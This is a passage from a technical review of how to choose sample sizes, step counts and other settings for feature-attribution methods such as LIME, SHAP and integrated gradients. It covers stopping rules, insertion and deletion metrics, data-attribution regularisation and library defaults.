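where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor of 2 is there because the test predicts whether a rerun would choose the same feature, and the rerun would have sampling error of its own.

If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make the observed difference significant and starts again with that number. Suppose 1,000 samples give a difference of 0.02 and $\tau = 0.5$. The square root is 0.0224, so the difference is 0.89 times the square root, and a rerun would reverse the order about 19% of the time. S-LIME would restart with $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.894)^2$, or about 3,400 samples.

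The user also sets a maximum number of samples, since two equally important features could otherwise keep the run going indefinitely. When the forecast exceeds this maximum, S-LIME runs once more at the maximum without testing. A finished run may therefore contain selections that never passed the test, and software should flag them. In the earlier tumour example, two features had similar local effects, and either could be selected fifth. With a maximum of 10,000 samples, the reported Jaccard index of 0.85 implies that one of them was selected in about 14 of 20 runs.

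S-LIME compares only the top two candidates at each step. If five rivals each had a 3% chance of overtaking the leader, each comparison would pass a 5% threshold, but the chance that at least one rival overtakes the leader could be as high as 15%. Zhou, Hooker and Wang describe a stricter version that adds up these probabilities, but they saw no loss of performance without it. Errors can also accumulate over the steps. If each of five independent selections has a 5% chance of changing in a rerun, the chance that at least one changes is about 23%.

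A simpler test is to run LIME several times and measure how well the runs agree. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani et al., 2020) proposes two indices for this. The Variables Stability Index measures whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a given feature gets similar coefficients across runs. Both range from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more stability. Reporting them separately shows which kind of instability is present. For instance, LIME might select income every time but give it a very different coefficient in each run.

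The indices are also useful for comparing software, and *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses them to evaluate implementations of LIME. Using them as a stopping test requires many evaluations. Ten runs of 5,000 samples take 50,000 evaluations, and the result describes the stability of a single 5,000-sample run. Nor can the indices be used to predict how many samples would be enough. If the selected features agree, the user can still average the coefficients from the ten runs, which reduces their sampling error to about a third.

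Slack and colleagues (2021) use a Bayesian version of LIME to get intervals and forecast how many samples are needed, all from a single run. Like BayLIME, it combines a prior with the sampled outputs. It gives each coefficient a credible interval, which contains the coefficient with a stated probability if the prior and the assumptions about the errors are right. Zhou, Hooker and Wang describe S-LIME as a frequentist counterpart that needs no prior.

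Once there are enough samples to outweigh the prior, the width of a credible interval shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample count. A 95% interval that runs from 0.12 to 0.20 after 1,000 samples is 0.08 wide, and narrowing it to 0.02 would take $1{,}000 \times (0.08/0.02)^2 = 16{,}000$ samples in total. The user can decide whether the 15,000 additional samples are worthwhile before running them.

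The model being explained usually gives the same output for the same input, so the noise in the regression is mostly the model's departure from linearity. More samples narrow these intervals by locating the best linear fit more precisely, but a narrow interval does not mean that the fit is good, and it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of kernel width.

### Stopping when the decision is clear

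Users often need only part of an explanation to be precise. Lenders in the United States, for example, must give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, and they usually list the few features that counted most against them. Kariyappa and colleagues designed SHAP@k to stop as soon as it has identified the top $k$ features.

The straightforward approach is to sample until the confidence interval of every feature is narrower than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. SHAP@k instead stops when the highest upper confidence bound among the features outside the current top $k$ exceeds the lowest lower bound among those in the top $k$ by no more than $\varepsilon$.

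Suppose $k = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and four features have these intervals:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

The lowest lower bound among the leaders is 0.21 and the highest upper bound among the rest is 0.20, so SHAP@k stops and returns A and B. The straightforward rule would keep sampling until A's interval shrank from 0.20 to 0.01, which would take 400 times as many samples, even though A is clearly in the top two.

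The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every returned feature has a Shapley value no more than $\varepsilon$ below that of the true $k$-th feature. For this to hold across all $d$ features at once, each interval may fail with probability at most $\delta/d$. If the estimation method can sample features separately, SHAP@k also uses each new draw on the two features that determine the comparison. KernelSHAP estimates all the Shapley values together, so it can use only the stopping rule.

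Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with $k = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The table gives the average number of model evaluations per explanation, and its last column gives the calculated number needed for exact Shapley values. This calculation applies because they filled in missing features from a single baseline applicant, so each coalition takes one evaluation.

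| Dataset (features) | KernelSHAP, all intervals | KernelSHAP@k | Separate sampling, all intervals | SamplingSHAP@k | Every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (61) | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| HELOC (23) | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 8,388,608 |
| UCI Credit Approval (15) | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 32,768 |
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 2,048 |

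The new rule reduced computation the most on German Credit, by factors of 8 and 14. But on the dataset with 11 features, evaluating every coalition would have taken less computation than any of the sampling methods and given exact scores. This comparison is worth making before choosing a stopping rule.

SHAP@k does not guarantee the order within the top $k$. If the order matters, Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it repeatedly, for the top one, the top two and so on.

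### Near-ties

Ranks can take much longer to converge than values. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 0.100 and 0.098, and a single draw for either has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 1,600 independent draws per feature, each estimate has a standard error of 0.005, or about 5% of the score. But the estimates would still be in the wrong order in 39% of runs. Reducing that to 5% takes about 54,000 draws per feature, 34 times as many.

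The number of draws needed to rank two features grows with the inverse square of the difference between their attributions, so halving the difference quadruples the number of draws. A test based on rank correlation or top-$k$ overlap can therefore keep failing long after the values are precise enough for practical use. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ in SHAP@k avoids this problem by allowing either of two nearly tied features in the list. With other methods, the user can report features as tied when the interval for their difference includes zero.

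### Repeated checks

A 95% confidence interval has its stated reliability when the user fixes the sample size in advance. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first success makes the run more likely to end on a chance fluctuation. If two features have equal scores and the user stops when a test at the 5% level finds a difference, the chance of a false difference is 5% with one check. It rises to 14% with five equally spaced checks, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

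SHAP@k checks its intervals after every new draw, but it adjusts them only for the number of features and not for the number of checks, so the stated probability isn't strictly guaranteed. With $\delta$ at one in a million, even 10,000 checks could raise the risk to at most 1% if the intervals were otherwise accurate. The repeated checks would matter much more with $\delta = 0.05$. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is least reliable for events as rare as one in a million.

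Rules based on the size of the standard deviation are less vulnerable, because the estimated standard deviation settles quickly, but they can still stop too soon at the start. Covert and Lee's published pseudocode for unbiased KernelSHAP checks for convergence after every sample, and after one sample the estimated variance is 0. Followed literally, the pseudocode would stop there, so an implementation needs a minimum sample size.

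One remedy is to check only at a few sizes chosen in advance, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 samples, and to divide the permitted error rate among them. Four checks at 1.25% each keep the total below 5%. This makes the intervals 27% wider, so reaching a given width takes about 60% more samples. Another option is to use a pilot run only to forecast the sample size, then discard it and start a new run of that size. In the KernelSHAP example, a pilot of 2,000 samples followed by 8,000 new ones would use 10,000 in total, and the final intervals would have their stated reliability.

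The table matches the tests to the methods. The costs are in addition to the run that the user keeps.

| Method | Test | What it can miss | Extra model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | completeness gap within 5% | errors that cancel between features | two forward passes |
| Integrated gradients | doubling test on values, ranks or top $k$ | steep parts of the path that both runs sample badly | none if the runs share points, otherwise half as many again |
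| SmoothGrad; Shapley values from random orderings | standard error compared with the range of scores | relative errors in small scores; fixed background rows | none |
| KernelSHAP | Covert and Lee's rule | relative errors in small scores; fixed background rows | none |
| Shapley values for many predictions | shapr's median rule | large errors in up to half of the predictions | none, but the bootstrap takes time |
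| Shapley values, top $k$ only | SHAP@k | order within the top $k$ | none |
| LIME, selected features | S-LIME's test | rivals below second place; imprecise coefficients | any samples discarded at a restart |
| LIME, features and coefficients | stability indices | errors that are the same in every run | one full run per repeat |
| LIME, coefficients | Bayesian intervals | poor linear fit; effect of the kernel width | none |
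| Mask optimisers | reruns from different starting masks | better masks that no run reached | one full run per starting mask |

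## Tuning against measures of explanation quality

Users cannot choose a defining setting, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, with a convergence test. Each value of the setting has its own limit, and computing those limits more precisely doesn't show which one to report. People therefore score the finished explanations with outcome measures and keep the setting that scores best. For images, the usual measures are the insertion and deletion scores.

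### How insertion and deletion scores work

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two scores as automatic tests that need no human judges. The insertion score for one image works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
2. Start from an image that should contain no information, such as a black or heavily blurred one.
3. Restore the original pixels a few at a time, most important first, and record the class probability after each step.
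4. Average the recorded probabilities to get the area under the curve. A higher score is better.

The deletion score starts from the intact image and replaces the most important pixels first, so a lower score is better.

Suppose an explanation ranks an image's four patches A, B, C, D. The probability of "dog" is 0.60 with A alone, 0.80 with A and B, 0.85 with the first three and 0.90 with all four, so the insertion score, which is the mean of these probabilities, is 0.79. Removing A from the full image lowers the probability to 0.50, and removing B, C and D in turn lowers it to 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10, so the deletion score, again the mean, is 0.23. The reverse ranking would get an insertion score of only 0.43.

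These scores also have settings. If the user restores two patches at a time, the insertion score rises from 0.79 to 0.85 although the explanation is the same, and swapping A and B no longer changes the score. The number of features per step is a budget setting if the target is the score with one feature at a time. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) restores 5% of the pixels per step. If the probability rises steadily from 0 to 1, the error bound for Riemann sums implies that the resulting score is within 0.05 of the score with one pixel at a time.

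Deletion and insertion metrics are defined partly by their replacement value, which is usually black for deletion and blur for insertion, according to Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The user must also choose which output to track. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens per step and tracks how often the predicted class flips, so a higher deletion score is better in that case.

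### What a better score shows about numerical accuracy

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, measured how such scores change with IG's step count. They tried to reproduce the results of IDGI, Yang and colleagues' add-on for IG and its variants. At each step along the path, IDGI divides the change in the model's output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients.

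IDGI's scores therefore always add up to the full change in output, so the completeness gap cannot reveal too few steps. For the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$ from the analysis of step counts, IDGI gives 1 and 1 with one step, 1.76 and 0.24 with ten, and 1.80 and 0.20 in the limit. The gap is 0 in all three cases. IG's scores converge to 2 and 0 instead.

Singhi and Kumari used ten ImageNet classifiers, each with the 33,000 to 39,000 images it labels correctly. The table shows the average insertion scores for InceptionV3.

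| Method | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| IG with IDGI | 0.195 | 0.302 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| Blur IG | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Blur IG with IDGI | 0.297 | 0.323 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.379 |

Plain IG's insertion score rose by only 8% between 16 and 128 steps. Over the same range, Swain and Singhi had found that IG's average completeness gap on InceptionV3 fell from 71% to 7%. The insertion score barely reflects this improvement because it depends only on how the attributions rank the pixels.

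A more accurate run can even score worse. On the classifier DenseNet169, the insertion score of Blur IG fell from 0.102 with 8 steps to 0.088 with 16, then barely changed as the step count rose to 128. A user who tuned the step count on this score would choose 8 steps, the least accurate run. Likewise, the gains in insertion score that Swain and Singhi report for their optimised points cannot replace a convergence test.

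The score is more useful as a warning that the step count is too low. If it still changes as the steps increase, some rankings are still changing. The score of IG with IDGI more than doubled between 8 and 128 steps, so 8 steps were clearly too few. Singhi and Kumari conclude that IDGI is more sensitive to the step count than the methods it modifies, and that each extra step beyond about 32 adds little. The second conclusion does not hold everywhere, since the score of IG with IDGI on DenseNet169 rose by another 45% between 32 and 128 steps.

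The step count also affected which method performed best. On InceptionV3, IDGI worked better with Blur IG than with IG at 8 or 16 steps, but worked better with IG from 32 steps on. Comparing methods at a single small step count can therefore favor the one that converges faster over the one that performs better once converged.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.348 for plain IG on InceptionV3, against 0.135 in Singhi and Kumari's reproduction. Yang and colleagues used 200 steps instead of 128, but this cannot explain much of the difference, since going from 64 to 128 steps added only 0.002. The two teams also used different versions of the classifiers, and Singhi and Kumari had to write much of the scoring code themselves. Yang and colleagues found that IDGI improved every method on every model, but in the reproduction it lowered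 the insertion score of Blur IG on three of the ten models.

### How tuning can mislead

If a user tries many settings and reports the best score on the same images, that score is too optimistic. Suppose ten kernel widths are equally good, and the average score of each has an independent random error of 0.02. The highest of the ten will exceed the true value by about 0.03 on average, and the user will believe one width is better than the others. Choosing the best-scoring map separately for each image makes this worse, because the score is then no longer an independent check on the map.

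Tuning can also favour a setting because the metric uses the same one. For example, a user might choose the fill value for occlusion by its deletion score on the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ with input (0.5, 0.9). The table shows the results when the metric replaces deleted features with 0 or with 0.4 (say, the dataset average).

| Fill value in occlusion | Occlusion scores | Deletion score, replacing with 0 | Deletion score, replacing with 0.4 |
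|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Lower scores are better, so under each version of the metric, the best fill is the replacement value that version uses. The user still doesn't know which fill suits the model, and now has to choose one for the metric instead of for the method.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a more general result for linear models. Occlusion, IG, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE get the best possible deletion scores if the metric replaces features with zeros. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible scores, because the effect of the noise depends on a feature's weight but not on its value.

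RISE, the masking method proposed along with the two scores, illustrates the overlap. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. The deletion score also hides pixels and measures how the output changes. In an example image of a goldfish, RISE got the best deletion score of the methods its inventors compared. The test resembles the way RISE computes its own scores, though RISE may well be a good method. Similarly, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory be unbeatable on a metric that tracks changes in probability after zeroing.

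Averaging scores over a dataset can hide how a setting affects individual images. Bansal and colleagues found that the effects of a new seed mostly cancel in such averages, and the effects of a defining setting, such as patch size, can cancel too. Suppose a large patch has an average insertion score of 0.60 on images of large objects and 0.20 on images of small ones, while a small patch has scores of 0.30 and 0.40. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, the large patch has the higher overall average, 0.40 to 0.35, but it is the worse choice for small objects.

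### Held-out cases and several metrics

One could reasonably argue that machine learning has long guarded against overfitting by testing on data not used for tuning, and that a setting that does well on several metrics is unlikely to be exploiting a quirk of one. Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, is a demanding test of this argument because it optimises the insertion and deletion scores directly. They trained a network on 10,000 ImageNet images to produce attribution maps, then tested it on 1,000 others.

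The gains carried over to the new images. Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for IG. Ra-NEM also did well on metrics it had not been trained on. Its maps changed the least of all nine methods when small noise was added to the input, and they changed almost completely when the model's weights were randomised, as they should.

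Held-out images protect against overfitting to particular pictures, but not against overfitting to the masking scheme. During training, Møller and colleagues replaced hidden pixels with black, blur or random noise, and the test used black and blur. They also compared three methods on the classifier ConvNeXt under each replacement:

| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
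| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The scores depend heavily on the replacement, but the order of the methods stays the same. This is encouraging, although Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements and the comparison covers only three methods with large differences between them. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods with 11 replacement schemes on over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking changed greatly between schemes. Two values of one setting probably differ less than two methods do, so their order is likely to be at least as sensitive to the replacement.

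The insertion ranking was much more stable across replacement schemes in that study, but this may reflect a flaw the schemes share. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues estimate that 80% of the insertion score comes from such unfamiliar images, so the score mainly measures how quickly an explanation gets the model back to familiar inputs. The replacement images are also meant to be empty, but the classifiers confidently predicted a class for most of them.

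Filling a deleted region with realistic content can put back the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model that fills in the deleted snow will draw more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image that produces zero activation just before the model's last layer. For the same degree of unfamiliarity, this image removed more information than the standard replacements did. But each model needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one.

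Adding metrics helps less when they all rely on the same operation. *Learn to Rank* (2026) evaluates its maps by insertion, by deletion, and by tracking accuracy as the most or the least important regions are removed. All four measures remove parts of the image, so the same artefact could raise a map's score on all of them. In Møller and colleagues' formal definition, which deletes the least important features first, the deletion score equals one minus the insertion score if both replace removed features in the same way.

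*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends combining insertion and deletion, or ROAR (which retrains the model after removing the highest-ranked features), with a measure of overlap between the map and regions that experts have marked. Measuring overlap does not depend on a replacement value for removed pixels. But if a model relies on a staining artefact, a faithful map will highlight the artefact and score badly on overlap.

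Neither precaution reveals differences between individual cases. Ra-NEM had the best average but came fifth on the classifier VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues also show single images on which Ra-NEM highlights the wrong area. Anyone who tunes a setting on an average should also look at the spread of scores, especially the worst cases.

### Settings in data attribution

Data attribution scores training examples instead of input features. These scores can be tested more directly, because a researcher can remove training examples, retrain the model and measure the effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, which they describe as the first systematic, large-scale study of how settings affect these methods.

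They tested four families of methods. Influence functions estimate how the model's output on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z_i$ had more or less weight. The version that they analyse in most detail is

$$\tau(z', z_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(z')^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $F$ is a matrix that summarises the gradients of all training examples. The regularisation term $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from blowing up in directions where the training gradients barely vary.

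TRAK and LoGra use similar formulas but first project the gradients to fewer dimensions, which saves memory and time. TracIn leaves out the inverse matrix and adds up products of gradients from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The outcome measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, a researcher draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a new model on each. The researcher then adds up the attribution scores of the training examples in each subset to predict the retrained model's output on the test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.

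Suppose three training examples have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Adding the scores gives predicted values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the subsets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If models retrained on these subsets output 2.1, 1.4 and 1.6, the method has ranked the first subset correctly and swapped the other two, so the LDS is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues retrained 50 models for each LDS. With 50 models, the rank correlation for a single test example has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true correlation is near 0, so detecting small differences requires averaging over many test examples. They tested a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 (two classes of small photographs), and the language model GPT-2 on the text collection WikiText-2. In each experiment they varied one or two settings and kept the others at their defaults.

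### Which settings mattered

The regularisation term $\lambda$ and the training epoch had some of the largest effects. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for a version of influence functions that approximates the inverse iteratively. The training epoch is the point in training from which the method takes the model's parameters. Users rarely think of it as a setting, but it was among the most sensitive ones for most methods. Five epochs worked best for one method on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-2. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

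In TRAK, the effect of adding projection dimensions depends on $\lambda$, which is 0 by default. More dimensions preserve more of the original gradients, which seems a reason to use as many as compute allows, but earlier work found that adding them could lower the LDS. Wang and colleagues traced this to $\lambda$. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly at low values of $\lambda$, but once they tuned $\lambda$, more dimensions gave a better score. Sweeping the dimensions alone, with $\lambda$ at its default, would have led to the wrong conclusion about their effect.

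Tuning on the LDS takes far more computation than tuning on insertion scores. An insertion score with 5% steps needs about 20 model evaluations per image, whereas an LDS needs dozens of complete training runs, and often hundreds or thousands. Researchers can reuse the retrained models to test every setting of the attribution method. But the best settings differed between tasks, so each new dataset or model needs its own retrained models. Most users can't retrain a large language model even once.

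Some applications have cheaper tests, such as checking whether the method finds deliberately mislabelled examples. These tests measure only one use of the scores.

### Choosing the regularisation without retraining

Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose $\lambda$ using only the original model. The LDS is hard to analyse because it depends on ranks and on the particular subsets drawn, so they replaced it with an ordinary correlation over all possible subsets. In their experiments, the LDS usually rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, so the best $\lambda$ is near the point where the derivative of this correlation changes from positive to negative.

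They proved that the derivative is positive whenever one quantity exceeds another. The first depends on retrained models, but the second does not:

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \nabla_\theta f(z')^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\, \nabla_\theta f(z').$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1 if the first is positive. Since the first is unknown without retraining, Wang and colleagues use 0.5 in its place. They compute $\xi$ for each candidate $\lambda$, average it over a set of test examples and pick the $\lambda$ whose average is closest to 0.5.

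Suppose, for example, that $F$ has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.0001, and that the squared gradient of the test example in each direction equals the eigenvalue. Then $\xi$ is 0.02 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.50 at $\lambda = 0.0014$ and 0.995 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Without regularisation, the inverse multiplies the weak direction by 10,000. At $\lambda = 0.0014$ it multiplies the weak direction by only 667 and the strong one still by almost 1. The procedure thus picks a value that damps the weak direction and hardly affects the strong one.

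Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on six combinations of data, model and projection: four on MNIST with logistic regression or a small network, one with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and one with a music-generating transformer. The selected $\lambda$ generally gave a much higher LDS than $\lambda = 0$ and was often close to the best value. The procedure also worked for TRAK, although they had derived it for influence functions. They also tried setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of $F$, but no single quantile did well in every setting.

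The theory does not explain why 0.5 is the right threshold. Wang and colleagues justify it by its success on the same six combinations they report, so the objection about selecting on reported cases applies. The risk is small here, because thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In the two-direction case, they would change $\lambda$ only to about 0.0011 and 0.0017. The mathematical condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof that the correlation rises at small $\lambda$ needs assumptions that do not always hold.

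This test left out GPT-2, which was in the sensitivity study, so the evidence for language models is missing. The procedure also selects only $\lambda$, so users still have to choose the training epoch, one of the most sensitive settings, by retraining or by convention. Wang and colleagues judged every result by the LDS, so their results don't show whether the same $\lambda$ would be best for a task such as finding mislabelled data.

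## Defaults, published practice and a procedure for choosing settings

### Software defaults

By default, Captum computes IG with 50 steps, Gauss-Legendre quadrature and a baseline of zeros. Alibi, a library for TensorFlow models, has the same three defaults, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*. The table also covers three packages for sampling methods: SHAP, LIME and *kernelshap*, which computes KernelSHAP in R.

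| Software and method | Default budget | Defaults that change the target | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, IG | 50 steps | baseline of zeros | completeness gap, on request |
| Captum, GradientShap | 5 samples | no added noise | completeness gap, on request |
| Alibi (Seldon), IG | 50 steps | baseline of zeros | completeness gap, by default |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | 2,048 coalitions plus 2 per feature | keeps only ten features | none |
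| SHAP, gradient explainer | 200 samples | none (the user supplies background rows) | variances, on request |
| LIME, tables | 5,000 samples | kernel width 0.75 × √columns, Euclidean distance; ten features | none |
| LIME, images | 1,000 samples | kernel width 0.25, cosine distance | none |
| *kernelshap* | every coalition for up to 8 features, otherwise at most 100 rounds of sampling; 200 background rows | none | standard errors and a convergence flag, by default |

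Only Alibi's IG and *kernelshap* return an error estimate by default. Alibi includes the completeness gap in every IG explanation. The *kernelshap* package applies Covert and Lee's stopping rule with a threshold of 0.005, half the value they suggested, and marks each prediction as converged or not. LIME returns an R² for its linear model, but this measures how well that model fits the samples, not how much the scores would change with new samples.

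Fifty steps, Captum's default, were more than enough for the weather model discussed earlier but too few for InceptionV3. Captum's guide illustrates this default with the function $\max(0, \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2))$, baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1). The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, with a gap of about 0.00001. The gap is this small only because the kink happens to lie halfway along the path. Gauss-Legendre points are symmetric about the middle, so with 50 points exactly half of the weight falls beyond the kink. With 51 steps, one point lands on the kink and the gap is about 3%. In another of the guide's examples, the kink lies a third of the way along, and even 100 steps leave a gap of 0.3%.

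The most consequential default in SHAP's KernelSHAP is feature selection. Since version 0.47.0, the software keeps ten features and gives the rest a score of 0. Suppose a model adds up 30 features that each contribute 0.01. The ten selected features must account for the full 0.30, so each gets a score of about 0.03, three times its actual contribution. Sampling more coalitions would not correct this, and the scores still add up to the right total. In Alibi's version, users can turn selection off by setting `l1_reg` to 0 or False, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*.

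SHAP's default number of coalitions also grows slowly with the number of features. It is enough to cover every coalition for models with up to 11 features, but it provides only 22 coalitions per feature for 100 features and four per feature for 1,000. SHAP evaluates each coalition on every background row, so with 30 features and 100 rows, the default takes about 211,000 model evaluations per explanation. By contrast, *kernelshap* evaluates the most heavily weighted coalitions exactly and samples the rest. For 12 features, it starts with 156 coalitions that carry 56% of the total kernel weight.

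The same method can have very different defaults in different libraries, so "LIME with default settings" is not a complete description of an explanation. DEEL-AI's Xplique library runs LIME with 150 samples and a kernel width of 45 with Euclidean distance by default, while the LIME package uses 1,000 samples and a width of 0.25 with cosine distance. DEEL-AI tells users to adapt the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the weights may be close to 0. Defaults also differ between Captum's GradientShap and SHAP's gradient explainer, which both average gradients over random baselines and points along the path. With the same baselines, Captum's default of 5 samples gives about six times the standard error of SHAP's default of 200.

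### How recent studies chose step counts

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) used IG to help language models correct their own written explanations. A model answered a question and explained its answer. It was then given the five words with the highest attributions and asked to revise the explanation.

To choose the step count, they tried nine values from 100 to 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three datasets. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps, so they used 500. The gap for Qwen fluctuated more and settled at a higher step count, so they used 1,000 for that model. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference.

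Their test does not quite match how they used the scores. The gap depends on the sum of the signed scores, but they used only the five words with the largest absolute scores. Those words could keep changing after the average gap has settled, or could be stable long before.

It is also unclear whether the task needed so many steps. Wang and Atanasova counted an explanation as unfaithful if it failed to mention an inserted word that had changed the model's answer. Revision with IG lowered the share of unfaithful explanations from 54.8% to 36.3%, and revision with attention weights, which need no integration, lowered it to 36.0%. Wang and Atanasova did not measure how this share varied with the step count.

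In their study of a language model's uncertainty, Achara and colleagues chose the number of steps separately for each baseline. One explanation averaged IG over 128 reference prompts, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the five that needed refinement. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every prompt had used 2,048 points. After the refinement, the gap averaged 0.004 (their limit was 0.01) and never exceeded 0.025 (their limit was 0.05).

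They checked the gap for each prompt before averaging, so errors on different prompts could not cancel. But they never ran the uniform 2,048-point version, so nobody knows how much accuracy the smaller allocation lost. The total of 73,216 also excludes the earlier runs and checks that identified the difficult prompts.

Lucatelli and colleagues compared runs of $m$ and $2m$ steps, then chose four steps for their interactive weather tool, or eight on a user's own graphics processor. They checked their published hurricane example with 64 steps. Using different settings is sensible here, since a user browsing many forecasts can tolerate errors that would matter in a published example.

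The step counts in these studies range from 4 to 2,048. The 20 to 300 steps advised in the original IG paper would have wasted computation on the weather model and been too few for the language models. A count chosen for one model, or even one baseline, can therefore be wrong for another. But the studies explained different outputs, used different baselines and accepted different errors, so they don't show that language models in general need a hundred times as many steps as weather models.

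### A procedure for choosing settings

The user should choose the defining settings first, because they determine what the later tests will measure, and should base them on the question the explanation is meant to answer. For example, a lender who wants to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her could use a typical approved applicant as the baseline. The default baseline of zeros would compare her with someone aged 0 who has no income.

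The user should also run the model on the baseline exactly as the attribution method will supply it. Achara and colleagues wanted to explain how adding a decisive test result to a medical question changed the model's uncertainty. Because the two prompts had different lengths, the researchers aligned the shorter one with the longer one, token by token. In one case, the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the aligned prompt. IG's scores added up to this second difference to within about 0.00001, so they passed the numerical check even though they explained a different comparison from the intended one.

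Next, before seeing the results, the user should set a tolerance that reflects how people will use the explanation. If a report prints scores to two decimal places, an error below 0.005 is a reasonable target. If the lender sends each applicant four reasons, the top four features must be stable, except where features are nearly tied. For their dense IG runs, Achara and colleagues required the scores at two resolutions to differ by at most 10% of the length of the score vector, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They describe these thresholds as operational choices, not guarantees of quality.

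A pilot then shows how the model behaves on varied cases, so it should include confident and borderline predictions, every important class, and inputs of different lengths. When Lucatelli and colleagues picked their high-error forecasts, they allowed at most ten from any one family of variables, because forecasts of vertical wind speed at high altitude would otherwise have made up many of those selected. The pilot should also be large enough to be likely to include difficult inputs. If 5% of inputs are difficult, a random pilot of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, while a pilot of 100 has a less than 1% chance.

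On the pilot cases, the user should double the budget until the results pass the chosen test. IG passes when the completeness gap is small and the scores are stable. For sampling methods, the standard errors of the scores are usually the best guide. More steps can exhaust memory, since Captum processes all of them in one batch by default. Its `internal_batch_size` setting divides the work into smaller batches without changing the integral.

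The budget that works for most pilot cases becomes the starting budget for the full set. The user should still test every explanation and raise the budget for each one that fails, up to a fixed maximum. Some texts in the BERT and RoBERTa experiments had large gaps even with thousands of steps, so without a maximum a few inputs could use most of the computation. Explanations that fail at the maximum should carry a warning.

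For methods with random draws, the user should then repeat some explanations with new seeds, and must also redraw any random background rows for each repeat. The LIME package has two seeds for images, one for the perturbations and one for dividing the image into superpixels. To measure sampling error alone, the user must hold the superpixel seed fixed, because changing it may change the features.

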